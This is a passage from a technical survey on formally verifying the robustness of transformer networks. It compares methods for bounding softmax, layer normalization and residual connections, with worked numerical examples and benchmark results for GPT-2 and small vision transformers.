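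A second experiment examined the sum of separate maxima directly. Ataei subtracted the linear approximation at the original input from blocks of GPT-2 and ran CROWN on the remainder. The theory predicted that bounding each operation separately would overestimate this remainder by a median factor of 140. CROWN's bounds were even looser, up to 2.3 times the prediction at the smaller radii. With softmax counted as one operation, most of the predicted excess came from the perceptron's activation function and the products of attention weights and values. Handling operations jointly could therefore tighten the bounds much more across a whole block than it does within one head, but nobody has yet built a joint bound for a full block.

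The certificate covers only a single head, with the perturbation starting after layer normalization. A proof about an image would have to start from the pixels, carry bounds through the patch embedding and normalization to get the token sets, and then carry them from the head's output to the next block. The GPT-2 results do not show how tight the bound would remain through these steps. At a radius of 1%, 94% of the heads tested were already in a regime where Ataei found every method loose on small artificial heads.

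Computing time is another obstacle. CROWN takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per head. With a varying query, the conic certificate took a median of 22 seconds for five tokens, 115 for nine and 382 for thirteen. Its matrix has about 2,500 rows at thirteen tokens, and would have about 31,000 for a head of the same size at 160 tokens, the compressed length of one camera image in Alpamayo-R1. The solver would also have to run again for every query and every output direction of interest. Ataei describes a sparser version that grows only linearly with the number of tokens and has the same theoretical guarantee, but has not measured how much accuracy it loses.

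## Bounding softmax

Softmax gives token $i$ the attention weight $a_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, which depends on the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ of all $K$ tokens that the query attends to. A linear bound on the weight is therefore a plane over a $K$-dimensional box of scores. The first transformer verifiers built these bounds by splitting softmax into functions of one variable, which are easy to bound tightly with lines.

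### Exponential, sum and reciprocal

Shi and colleagues bound each exponential, add the bounds, bound the reciprocal of the sum and multiply the result by the bound on $e^{s_i}$. That last product needs bounding planes like those for queries and keys, which add their own error. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{s_i}$ removes it:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{s_j - s_i}}.$$

The zonotope verifier DeepT uses this form. The form also helps because it contains only differences of scores. If a change in the image raises $s_i$ and $s_j$ by the same amount, their difference stays the same, and a verifier that represents the scores as linear expressions can cancel the common part.

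The exponential, the sum and the reciprocal remain to be bounded. Take two tokens whose scores both lie in $[-1, 1]$. Their difference $d = s_2 - s_1$ lies in $[-2, 2]$, and the first token's weight is $a_1 = 1/(1 + e^d)$, which falls from 0.881 at $d = -2$ to 0.119 at $d = 2$. An upper bound on the weight needs a lower bound on the sum. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) puts together linear bounds from earlier verifiers, which give the following calculation.

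1. The tangent to the exponential at $d = -1$ gives $e^d \ge 0.368\,(d + 2)$. A steeper tangent would fit the right half better, but it would be negative at the left end, and the sum has to stay positive for the last step.
2. The sum $q = 1 + e^d$ is then at least $1 + 0.368\,(d+2)$, which puts $q$ between 1 and 8.39. Its true minimum is 1.14.
3. The reciprocal lies below the line that joins its end points on $[1, 8.39]$, so $1/q \le 1.119 - 0.119\,q$.

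Together these give $a_1 \le 1 - 0.044\,(d + 2)$. At $d = 2$, where the true weight is 0.119, the bound is 0.825. Over about two thirds of the range, the bound is looser than the constant 0.881, the largest value the weight can take. Step 3 has to cover the whole range of $q$, including values that are possible only because of the error in step 1, and the line it produces is nearly flat.

Wei and colleagues saw the same effect in randomly generated examples. For tokens with small weights, the average gap between the step-by-step upper bound and the true weight was at least ten times the gap left by the constant bound.

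### Drawing the plane last

Wei and colleagues bound softmax with curves and replace them with planes only at the end. They look for a concave upper bound and a convex lower bound, because any plane tangent to such a curve is itself a valid bound. A convex optimisation solver can also use the curves directly.

Let $\underline{a}_i$ and $\overline{a}_i$ be the smallest and largest values of the weight over the box. Keeping the exponentials exact and relaxing only the reciprocal gives the upper bound

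$$a_i \;\le\; \overline{a}_i + \underline{a}_i - \overline{a}_i\,\underline{a}_i \sum_j e^{s_j - s_i}.$$

A second bound goes through the logarithm. The function $\log a_i = -\log \sum_j e^{s_j - s_i}$ is concave in the scores, so the only thing left to relax is the exponential that turns the logarithm back into a weight:

$$a_i \;\le\; \underline{a}_i + (\overline{a}_i - \underline{a}_i)\,\frac{\log a_i - \log \underline{a}_i}{\log \overline{a}_i - \log \underline{a}_i}.$$

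Wei and colleagues prove that the logarithmic upper bound is never looser than the first one, which is never looser than the step-by-step bound. In the two-token example at $d = 0$, where the true weight is 0.5, the three upper bounds are 0.665, 0.790 and 0.912. With more than two tokens, either of the new lower bounds can be tighter, and one variant of the logarithmic bound works best when a single token receives most of the attention.

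The new bounds helped much more with images than with text. Wei and colleagues trained three small attention networks on the MNIST handwritten-digit dataset and tried to verify 500 test images, using tangent planes inside a CROWN-type verifier. For the medium network at a radius of about five brightness steps, the share of verified images rose from 30.0% with step-by-step bounds to 71.6% with the best new bounds. For the largest network at six steps, it rose from 1.6% to 11.6%. On a transformer that classifies film reviews, the gain never exceeded about two percentage points.

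### A plane through the corner

*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) skips the decomposition. A weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so its largest value occurs at one known corner of the box. *GaLileo* sets the upper plane equal to the true weight at that corner and chooses a slope for each score separately. Each slope is the smaller of the weight's derivative at the corner and its average slope along the edge of the box that leaves the corner in that score's direction. This takes about $2n$ calculations for $n$ scores, whereas extending the usual case distinctions for one-variable functions would take up to $3^n$.

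For the two-token example, the derivative is 0.105 and the average slope is 0.190, so the bound is $0.881 - 0.105\,(d+2)$. The table compares the linear upper bounds at three points, with the planes of Wei and colleagues taken as tangents at $d = 0$.

| Upper bound on $a_1$ | $d = -2$ | $d = 0$ | $d = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| Step by step | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.825 |
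| Tangent to the exponential–reciprocal bound | 1.000 | 0.790 | 0.580 |
| Tangent to the logarithmic bound | 1.046 | 0.665 | 0.284 |
| GaLileo | 0.881 | 0.671 | 0.461 |

The logarithmic tangent is best in the middle and on the right, and GaLileo's plane is best on the left.

However, GaLileo's published formula is not always sound. Suppose $s_1$ lies in $[0, 3]$ and $s_2$ in $[-3, 0]$. The first token's weight is smallest at $s_1 = s_2 = 0$, where it is 0.5, and the formula gives the lower plane $0.5 + 0.151\,s_1 - 0.151\,s_2$. At $s_1 = 3$, $s_2 = -3$, this plane reaches 1.41, which is above the true weight of 0.998. The plane is a correct bound along each edge from the corner $s_1 = s_2 = 0$, but when both scores move away from that corner together, the weight levels off while the plane keeps rising. With two tokens, one of the two planes fails in this way on every box where the weight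 stays on one side of ½, although the error is small on small boxes. The radii that Zhang and colleagues obtained are therefore proven only if their program used a corrected formula.

With that reservation, Zhang and colleagues' average certified radii for a single perturbed word were between 1.00 and 2.91 times those of Shi and colleagues, although the abstract gives a maximum of 3.24. Computing time was about the same. The gains were at most 9% for three-layer models on one of the two datasets and largest for six-layer models on the other. Zhang and colleagues also tested three small vision transformers on MNIST. With two layers, the average certified radius was 0.00068 when every pixel could change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about a sixth of one step in an 8-bit image.

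### Using the sum of the weights

All these planes bound one weight at a time, but the weights of a query must also sum to 1. DeepT used this constraint, while Shi and colleagues did not. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a proof depends on it. Suppose three weights lie in $[0.5, 0.7]$, $[0.3, 0.5]$ and $[0.2, 0.4]$. From the intervals alone, a verifier could not prove that the first token gets the most attention, because the first two weights could both be 0.5. But the lower bounds already sum to 1, so the weights can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

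What a verifier usually needs is a bound on a weighted sum $\sum_j c_j a_j$. The coefficient $c_j$ measures how much token $j$'s value adds to the final margin. Take three tokens with scores in $[-1, 1]$ and coefficients 0, 1 and 2. Each weight then lies between

$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + 2e} = 0.063 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e}{e + 2e^{-1}} = 0.787.$$

With separate intervals, the lower bound puts the second and third weights at their minimum and equals $0.063 + 2 \times 0.063 = 0.190$. Softmax weights must sum to 1, but these three add up to only 0.914 even with the first at its maximum. Under the sum constraint, the missing 0.086 must go to the second or third token, and giving it to the second raises the bound least. The second weight becomes 0.150, and the bound rises to $0.150 + 2 \times 0.063 = 0.276$.

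This is still too low. The first weight reaches 0.787 only when the other two scores are both $-1$, which makes the other two weights equal. The combination 0.787, 0.150 and 0.063 lies within every interval and sums to 1, but no scores in the box produce it.

### The exact minimum over a box of scores

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found that this kind of relaxation is unnecessary. Given fixed coefficients and an interval $[l_j, u_j]$ for each score, a short algorithm finds the exact minimum of

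$$F(s) = \frac{\sum_j c_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The minimum lies at a corner of the box, because $F$ is a weighted average of the coefficients. If all scores but one are fixed, raising the remaining score pulls the average toward that token's coefficient. When the coefficient is below the average of the others, raising the score always lowers $F$, so $F$ is smallest at the upper end of the score's interval. When it is above, raising the score always increases $F$, so $F$ is smallest at the lower end. This property was already known for ratios of linear functions.

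A box with $K$ scores has $2^K$ corners, but sorting the tokens by coefficient leaves only $K + 1$ to check. Let $\rho$ be the minimum of $F$ over the box. Then $\sum_j (c_j - \rho)\,e^{s_j}$ is zero at the best scores and never negative elsewhere in the box, so the best scores also minimise this sum. Each term contains only one score, so the sum is smallest when every token with $c_j < \rho$ has its score at the upper end and every token with $c_j > \rho$ has its score at the lower end. If $c_j = \rho$, the term is zero and either end works. In increasing order of $c_j$, the first few scores are therefore at their upper ends and the rest at their lower ends. Since $\rho$ is not known in advance, the verifier can try all $K + 1$ dividing points.

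1. Sort the tokens so that $c_1 \le c_2 \le \dots \le c_K$.
2. Subtract the largest $u_j$ from the ends of all the intervals, which changes no ratio and prevents overflow. Then compute $L_j = e^{l_j}$ and $U_j = e^{u_j}$.
3. Build running sums of $U_j$ and $c_j U_j$ from the left, and of $L_j$ and $c_j L_j$ from the right.
4. For each $m$ from 0 to $K$, use these sums to compute

$$\tau_m = \frac{c_1 U_1 + \dots + c_m U_m + c_{m+1} L_{m+1} + \dots + c_K L_K}{U_1 + \dots + U_m + L_{m+1} + \dots + L_K},$$

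and return the smallest.

In the three-token example, $L = 0.368$ and $U = 2.718$ for every token. The four candidates are $\tau_0 = 1$, $\tau_1 = 0.320$, $\tau_2 = 0.595$ and $\tau_3 = 1$. The exact minimum is 0.320, while the weight intervals with the sum constraint give 0.276.

Sorting takes most of the running time, which grows as $K \log K$. With 16 tokens, the algorithm took 0.4 milliseconds, while a search through all 65,536 corners took 114 milliseconds. No higher bound is sound for a verifier that has only the coefficients and the score intervals, because scores within those intervals attain the minimum.

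### Results on image classifiers

Rezazadeh and Davoodi built the algorithm into a CROWN-type verifier, Vertex-CROWN. A CROWN pass supplies the score intervals, and a lower bound on each token's contribution supplies $c_j$. For networks with a perceptron after the attention layer, they also run ordinary CROWN and keep the better of the two bounds for each rival class.

| Model | ε | CROWN | With exact softmax | Images counted |
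|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% | Correctly classified |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% | Correctly classified |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% | Correctly classified |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% | Correctly classified |
| Fashion-MNIST, full block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% | All |
| Fashion-MNIST, smaller full block | 0.02 | 9.6% | 25.2% | All |
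| CIFAR-10 in grey, full block | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% | All |

The first four rows exclude images that the network misclassifies without a perturbation. This hardly matters for telling 0 from 1, where accuracy is above 99%, but it matters more for the ten-digit model, which classifies only 87.5% of images correctly. The last three rows count a misclassified image as a failure, so the two groups of rates are not directly comparable. The larger Fashion-MNIST network classifies 70.8% of images correctly, which is the most that any verifier could certify.

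The largest gains come from the easiest task, distinguishing 0s from 1s. At a radius of 0.03, or nearly eight brightness steps, the exact bound proves most images safe in this task but almost none with all ten digits. The full blocks add a residual connection and a perceptron, but they are still single blocks without layer normalization.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi also varied the number of tokens on synthetic heads. With 4 tokens, the exact bound certified 18.0% of 600 cases and the logarithmic bound of Wei and colleagues certified 12.8%. With 16 tokens, the rates were 0.7% and zero, and with 32 or more, neither method certified anything. Most of the decline occurred because there was much less robustness to prove. The average margin remaining after the best attack shrank from 0.25 with 4 tokens to 0.01 with 128, while the average gap between the attack and the exact bound grew only from 0.46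 to 0.54.

Results were mixed against slower verifiers. On 24 small problems with four tokens and ε = 0.05, Vertex-CROWN proved 15 in an average of 0.03 seconds. α-CROWN and a branch-and-bound search with a ten-minute limit each proved 12, averaging 1.5 and 268 seconds respectively. On a residual attention block at ε = 0.03, α-CROWN led 41.0% to 33.7%, because tuning slopes across the whole network helped more than an exact softmax. On full MNIST blocks, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN alone. Almost all of the extra time goes into computing the intervals and coefficients, with a negligible amount spent on sorting.

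### When an exact bound is still loose

The algorithm is exact for the box of scores, but the scores that images can produce usually fill only part of the box. Suppose that two tokens always have the same score $t$, which varies in $[-1, 1]$, and that their coefficients are 0 and 1. Both weights are then ½, so the output is always ½. But the box also contains the corner $(1, -1)$, where the output is 0.119, so Vertex-Softmax returns 0.119.

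Attention scores tend to move together because all the scores of one query contain the same query vector. Zhang, Huang and colleagues avoided some of this loss by writing the difference between two scores as a single quadratic expression in the perturbation. They used this to prove which token receives the most attention in the first layer of a small transformer. Their success rate matched the limit set by a strong attack at all six radii, while CROWN's rate was 7.5 to more than 40 percentage points lower.

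Fixing the coefficients in advance loses the relation between a token's score and its value. In the earlier example, where a token's value falls as its score rises, the exact softmax bound is therefore no better than the +0.124 from separate ranges, although the output is always negative. The bound loosens further when the verifier adds up the minima of several queries, because each minimum may occur on a different image.

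Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured these losses on very small networks. For a head with one query, replacing the logarithmic bound with the exact one improved the result by 0.048. The remaining error was 0.205, of which 0.157 came from the bounds on the values and 0.048 from treating the scores as independent. In a network with a ReLU layer after the attention, relaxing that layer worsened the result by 0.625.

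### Softmax or the products?

Researchers disagree about which part of attention is the main obstacle to verification. Rezazadeh and Davoodi say transformers remain harder to verify than feedforward networks because of softmax. Ataei argues that the difficulty comes from multiplying a varying query by the keys, not from softmax. Liu and colleagues also single out the dot products. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, tune the planes that bound each product and treat tighter softmax bounds as a separate improvement that could be added later. They report that tuning these planes alone verified 85% of the cases on which existing methods had failed.

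The disagreement is partly about what "obstacle" means. Ataei's argument is about how hard it is to compute the exact worst case. Ataei also shows that sorting solves the problem when each score has its own interval, so Vertex-Softmax is evidence for this side too. The problem becomes NP-hard when the scores come from a query and a key that both vary. Softmax also remains stable in long sequences. Ataei proves that the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most half the spread of the changes in the scores. If one score rises by 0.2 and the others stay the same, the weights change by at most 0.1 in total, whether there are ten tokens or ten thousand.

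Rezazadeh and Davoodi study where existing verifiers lose precision. On the 16-token model that distinguishes 0 from 1, a better treatment of softmax nearly quadrupled the number of proofs at ε = 0.03, and on the 49-token model it roughly doubled the number. The old softmax bounds were clearly a major obstacle on these models.

Measurements on GPT-2 do not support either side's explanation as a general account of lost precision. The perceptron's activation function and the products of weights and values made up 79% to 92% of the excess that Ataei predicted for GPT-2. Softmax, the query–key products and layer normalization together made up at most 21%. The perturbations in these measurements were at most 0.2% of a token's length, and softmax is almost linear over such short distances.

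A poor softmax bound weakens verification more as the radius grows. On the larger Fashion-MNIST block, the exact treatment raised the average lower bound on the margin by 0.2 at ε = 0.01, by 6.4 at 0.02 and by 33.6 at 0.03. The share of certified images rose from 45.6% to 48.4% at ε = 0.01 and from zero to 5.8% at 0.03. The exact treatment therefore improves the margin bound most at radii where few proofs succeed even with it.

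## Bounding layer normalization

Written out for coordinate $k$ of a token $x$ with $d$ coordinates, layer normalization computes

$$y_k = \gamma_k\,\frac{x_k - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \eta}} + \beta_k, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2 .$$

Linear relaxations and zonotopes handle the mean subtraction exactly, because each centred coordinate $x_k - \mu$ is a fixed weighted sum of the token's coordinates. They also handle multiplying by $\gamma_k$ and adding $\beta_k$ exactly. The division is the hard step, because the divisor depends on the same uncertain values as the numerator.

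### Two coordinates

The smallest example is a token with coordinates $m + \delta$ and $m - \delta$. Its mean is $m$, its centred coordinates are $\pm\delta$ and its variance is $\delta^2$. Leaving out $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the output is

$$\pm\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + \eta}}.$$

Without $\eta$, the output would be ±1 for every nonzero $\delta$, with a jump where $\delta$ changes sign. The constant turns this jump into a steep slope of $1/\sqrt{\eta}$ at $\delta = 0$. For $\eta = 0.00001$, a common choice, the slope is about 316. If $\delta$ ranges over $[-0.01, 0.01]$, each output ranges from −0.95 to 0.95, nearly the full range between its limits of −1 and 1.

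Real tokens rarely come near this case. A small change to the coordinates moves the normalized vector by at most $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \eta}$ times as much, for a token of any length. That factor is about 1 when the standard deviation is 1 and about 10 when it is 0.1. It approaches 316 only if all the coordinates are almost equal. Even a blank image patch does not usually produce such a token, because the transformer adds a position vector whose coordinates differ.

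The set that a verifier computes can still come close to the steep part even when no real token does. Suppose a long token has centred coordinates that are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and earlier bounds allow each coordinate to move independently by 0.5 in either direction. About 38% of the ranges then include zero, and the standard deviation could fall to 0.65. If each coordinate can move by 2 instead, 95% of the ranges include zero, and the standard deviation could fall to 0.11. The factor $1/\sigma$ could then be as high as 9, although it is 1 for the actual token.

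### Bounding the division step by step

Shi and colleagues split the division into operations that they can enclose with lines or planes.

1. They square each centred coordinate. The upper line joins the end points of the curve, and the lower line is a tangent.
2. They average the squares and add $\eta$, which is linear.
3. They take the square root. Here the lower line joins the end points, and the upper line is the tangent at the midpoint.
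4. They take the reciprocal, with a line through the end points above and the tangent at the midpoint below.
5. They multiply the reciprocal by $x_k - \mu$, using the same kind of planes as for queries and keys.

The third step takes a square root, whose input cannot be negative, so Shi and colleagues require every lower line for a square in the first step to stay at or above zero. The tangent to $x^2$ at $p$ is $2px - p^2$. On the range $[0.2, 1]$, the tangent at the midpoint, 0.6, falls to −0.12 at the left end. The tangent at 0.4 qualifies because it falls only to 0 at that end, though the true square there is 0.04. If the range includes zero, the only tangent that qualifies is the horizontal line at zero, and the coordinate adds nothing to the lower bound on the variance. When this happens to many coordinates, the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes small and the upper bound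 on the output becomes large.

The table shows how much the result of doing the five steps in interval arithmetic differs from the true output in the two-coordinate example, for $\eta = 0.00001$.

| Range of $\delta$ | True output | Intervals, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | about 1 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.95 to 0.95 | −3.2 to 3.2 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | −1.00 to 1.00 | −31.6 to 31.6 |

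In the last row, the upper bound combines $\delta = 0.1$ with a standard deviation computed from $\delta = 0$. Widening the range loosens the bound proportionally, although the true output can never exceed 1.

A zonotope gives much tighter bounds in the first row. The verifier encloses the square, the square root and the reciprocal in bands, as it does ReLU. The last step also multiplies two zonotopes, an operation that DeepT, the verifier in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), has for the dot products in attention. For $\delta$ between 0.9 and 1.1, the output is bounded between about 0.98 and 1.02. When $\delta$ rises by a tenth, its reciprocal falls by about a tenth, and the shared noise term lets the two changes cancel.

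This advantage disappears when the range is centred on zero. The best line for $\delta^2$ on $[-0.1, 0.1]$ is flat, so the zonotope represents the square by a constant and a new noise term independent of $\delta$. Linear relaxation has the same problem, since both of its bounding lines for the square are also flat.

Bounding each coordinate's square separately can also make the upper bound on the variance too high. Ataei considers a token with $d$ coordinates that can move by a total distance of at most $\rho$ in any direction. The part of the variance that is quadratic in the movement is then at most $\rho^2/d$. A verifier that bounds each square separately has to let every coordinate use almost the whole distance at once, so its bound is $(d-1)\rho^2/d$. For GPT-2 small, which has 768 coordinates per token, this is 767 times the true maximum. The factor is just under 4 if each coordinate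 can instead move independently within its own interval.

Normalization nevertheless added little error in Ataei's measurements on GPT-2 blocks, because the perturbations were so small that the quadratic terms in the variance were tiny and few ranges could include zero.

### Bounding the division as a whole

A centred coordinate cannot be large while the standard deviation is small. If one centred coordinate equals $t$, the others must add up to $-t$, so their squares add up to at least $t^2/(d-1)$. The variance is therefore at least

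$$\frac{1}{d}\left(t^2 + \frac{t^2}{d-1}\right) = \frac{t^2}{d-1},$$

and dividing $t$ by the standard deviation gives at most $\sqrt{d-1}$ in absolute value. Zhang, Huang and colleagues use this limit to tighten their bounds after each normalization. With two coordinates it is 1, so it replaces the 31.6 in the table with the best possible constant.

After layer normalization, the range for coordinate $k$ is never wider than $2|\gamma_k|\sqrt{d-1}$, regardless of the perturbation radius, the number of earlier layers, or how loose their bounds were. Bounds without this limit can keep growing. But for a token with 768 coordinates, the limit still allows a normalized coordinate to reach a magnitude of 27.7 before scaling by $\gamma_k$, while its typical magnitude is about 1. A verifier that has to rely on this limit for most coordinates is unlikely to prove anything about the next attention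 layer.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues also preserve the constraint that the centred coordinates sum to zero. They represent sets by constrained polynomial zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes by allowing products of noise terms and equations that the noise terms must satisfy. These equations remain valid in later layers, where they can still be used to rule out combinations of noise terms that violate them. The equations do not make the division exact, so the method still adds independent error terms for it.

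### RMS normalization

Many recent language models use root-mean-square (RMS) normalization, which leaves out the mean:

$$y_k = \gamma_k\,\frac{x_k}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2 + \eta}}.$$

RMS normalization omits the mean subtraction, which is easy to bound, but keeps the division, which is hard to bound. For the token $(\delta, -\delta)$, whose mean is zero, RMS normalization and layer normalization give identical outputs, so the slope of 316 remains.

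Layer normalization and RMS normalization differ when the coordinates have a common offset. For the token $(5 + \delta, 5 - \delta)$, layer normalization subtracts the 5 and again has a slope of 316 at $\delta = 0$. RMS normalization returns $(5+\delta)/\sqrt{25 + \delta^2 + \eta}$ for the first coordinate, with a slope of only 0.2. It is steep only where all coordinates are near zero, while layer normalization is steep wherever they are nearly equal. An offset also keeps more ranges away from zero, which gives better lower bounds on the squares. RMS normalization therefore helps little if the coordinates already average close to zero. It also barely changes the upper limit on a normalized coordinate, which is $\sqrt{d}$ instead of $\sqrt{d-1}$, or the excess from squaring coordinates separately in Ataei's example, which is 768 instead of 767.

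### Leaving out the division

In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the division by the standard deviation from the network's layer normalization. The remaining steps, subtracting the mean and applying $\gamma$ and $\beta$, are linear. Liu and colleagues used the same simplification in 2026.

To measure the effect, Shi and colleagues trained small text classifiers with standard normalization, with normalization that omits the division, and with no normalization. They then computed the largest radius, in Euclidean distance, within which they could perturb one word's vector and still prove that the label would not change. The table shows averages over ten test sentences. The last two columns divide this radius by the distance to the nearest real word that would change the label.

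| Dataset and layers | Accuracy, standard / no division | Radius, standard | Radius, no division | Radius, no normalization | Share of word distance, standard | Share of word distance, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 91.7% / 91.5% | 0.019 | 0.483 | 0.447 | 0.13% | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 | 92.0% / 91.5% | 0.002 | 0.149 | 0.154 | 0.016% | 14% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, 1 | 83.0% / 83.2% | 0.013 | 0.454 | 0.447 | 0.08% | 69% |
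| Stanford Sentiment Treebank, 2 | 82.5% / 83.5% | 0.003 | 0.315 | 0.306 | 0.017% | 50% |

Leaving out the division increased the verified radius by a factor of roughly 25 to 100. This understates the difference, because the word vectors were much further apart in the standard models. The nearest label-changing word was about 15 units away on average in those models, compared with about 1 or less in the models without division. As a share of that distance, the verified radius was several hundred to several thousand times larger without the division. The vectors were probably further apart in the standard models because these models normalize them immediately, which cancels their overall scale and lets training make them large.

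The loss also grew faster with depth in the standard models. Going from one layer to two cut their share of the word distance by factors of about 8 on Yelp and 5 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, compared with 3.4 and 1.4 for the models without the division.

Shi and colleagues attribute the loose bounds to centred coordinates whose ranges include zero. This probably does not happen much at the first normalization. The vectors have 256 coordinates, so two words a distance of 15 apart typically differ by about 1 in each coordinate, while a perturbation of radius 0.019 changes no coordinate by more than 0.019. Most of the loss must build up later in the network, where the ranges are wider.

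The experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from the verifier. The word distance is only an upper bound on the true robust radius, since some vector between two words might change the label at a much shorter distance. The standard models could therefore be more fragile than their word distances indicate. For the models without division, the proofs reached up to 69% of the upper bound, so their true radius is known fairly precisely.

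The change lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank accuracy rose slightly. But these networks had only one or two layers, and removing normalization altogether did about as well. The results are therefore weak evidence about deep vision transformers, where normalization also keeps the scale of the tokens under control during training. A developer can't delete the division from a finished network and keep its weights, because the later layers were trained on rescaled tokens. The developer has to train a new network, and a proof about the new network does not apply to the original.

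### Other ways to avoid the division

Batch normalization does divide by a standard deviation, but not by the current token's. During training it computes a mean and variance for each coordinate across a batch of examples. At inference it uses stored values $m_k$ and $v_k$:

$$y_k = \gamma_k\,\frac{x_k - m_k}{\sqrt{v_k + \eta}} + \beta_k .$$

Everything except $x_k$ is now constant, so a verifier can merge the whole operation into a neighbouring weight matrix without loss. The vision transformers in the annual verification competition use batch normalization. Like leaving out the division, batch normalization requires a network trained that way, and it changes how the network handles unusual inputs. If a dark or high-contrast image doubles all the centred coordinates of a token, layer normalization cancels nearly all of the change, whereas batch normalization passes it on. Lipschitz transformers,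 which limit how much any input change can affect the output, also need a substitute for standard layer normalization because its slope is steep.

Two other workarounds leave the trained weights unchanged but prove less. The first starts the perturbation after normalization, as Ataei's certificates for single heads do. The second freezes the divisor at its original value, as Ataei does in the last normalization when using a head's output to measure its direct contribution to the model's final scores. This makes the contribution linear, but in the real network the divisor would change with the token.

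### Results with standard layer normalization

In their comparison, Shi and colleagues proved the radii of 0.002 to 0.019 for networks with the standard division, but only for one or two layers and one perturbed word. Zhang, Huang and colleagues kept the division in two pretrained language models, BERT-tiny and GPT-2, and perturbed all tokens at once.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues' first-layer result for GPT-2 directly tests bounds on layer normalization, because GPT-2 normalizes tokens before computing attention scores. With every coordinate of every token vector free to move by 0.001, they proved which token receives the most attention in 70.2% of cases, compared with 43.5% using CROWN and 52.3% using interval arithmetic. An attack failed in 72.7% of cases, so at most another 2.5 percentage points could be proved. The property concerns attention within one layer, not the model's final output.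 For later layers and the output, they estimate part of the approximation error by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample to these results, but the results are not strict proofs because a sampled estimate can miss the worst case.

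## Carrying bounds through many transformer layers

Bounds loosen quickly across attention layers because the error of the planes around each product grows with the square of the half-widths. In a head with 64 coordinates per query, the worst-case score error is 0.32 at half-widths of 0.1, and it quadruples if the half-widths double from one layer to the next. The table covers a query that attends to two tokens with equal scores and counts only the error from the planes.

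| Layer | Half-width of queries and keys | Score error | Range of each attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | ±0.32 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.2 | ±1.28 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.4 | ±5.12 | 0.00004 to 0.99996 |

By the third layer, the bounds no longer determine which token the query attends to. The head's output could be almost anywhere between the two tokens' values, and this wide range goes into the perceptron and then into the next block's queries and keys.

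Wide score ranges also weaken the softmax bound. Shi and colleagues bound each exponential from below by a tangent that has to stay positive, so it must touch the curve less than 1 unit from the left end of the range. If a score ranges over $[-5, 5]$, the tangent is below 0.19 at the right end, where the exponential is about 148. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a worse failure with zonotopes. When score ranges are wide, the computed range of the softmax denominator can include zero, which leaves the reciprocal with no finite bound. The paper's method avoids the reciprocal by working with the logarithm of the sum.

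### What residual connections preserve

Because of the residual connections, a token after $L$ blocks is its original embedding plus $2L$ updates. Zonotopes represent these additions exactly, as *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes in its overview of zonotope operations. But this requires the verifier to describe the token and its update with the same noise terms.

Suppose a block's update to a single number $z$ is $-\tfrac12 z$, so the block returns $\tfrac12 z$. If $z$ starts in $[-1, 1]$, its true range after six blocks is about $[-0.016, 0.016]$. Interval arithmetic treats $z$ and its update as independent, so it multiplies the width by 1.5 in every block and ends with about $[-11.4, 11.4]$, which is $3^6 = 729$ times too wide. With twelve blocks, the factor exceeds 500,000. A verifier that keeps $z$ in its formulas gets the exact range at any depth.

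Real updates are nonlinear, and only their linear part cancels this way. The residual connection also carries each block's relaxation error, along with the token, into all later blocks.

Verifiers still need intervals to draw their lines and planes. Computing these intervals loosens the later bounds only when a verifier discards the linear expressions and continues from the intervals alone.

### Forward and backward bounds

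A verifier can carry linear bounds through a network in two ways. A forward method stores a lower and an upper bound for each value, both linear functions of the input, and uses them to compute the bounds for the next layer. A backward method, such as CROWN, starts from a value in a later layer and works back toward the input.

This distinction matters when two values share a source. Let $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ with $h$ in $[-1, 1]$, and suppose the next layer copies $r$ into two neurons, $a$ and $b$, so $a - b$ is always 0. A forward method might have the bounds $\tfrac12 h \le a \le \tfrac12(h+1)$ and the same for $b$. To bound $a - b$ from below, it subtracts the upper function of $b$ from the lower function of $a$ and gets $-\tfrac12$. A backward method first writes $a - b = r - r = 0$, so it never needs linear bounds for the ReLU. A zonotope works forward but also gets 0, because $a$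 and $b$ share the noise term for the ReLU's error.

Shi and colleagues show the same effect in a general feedforward network. When forward bounds pass through a weight matrix $W$, the gap between the lower and upper coefficients is multiplied by the absolute values $|W|$, so it can grow quickly with depth. In a backward pass, the gap is multiplied by $W$, whose positive and negative entries can partly cancel.

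### The first transformer verifier

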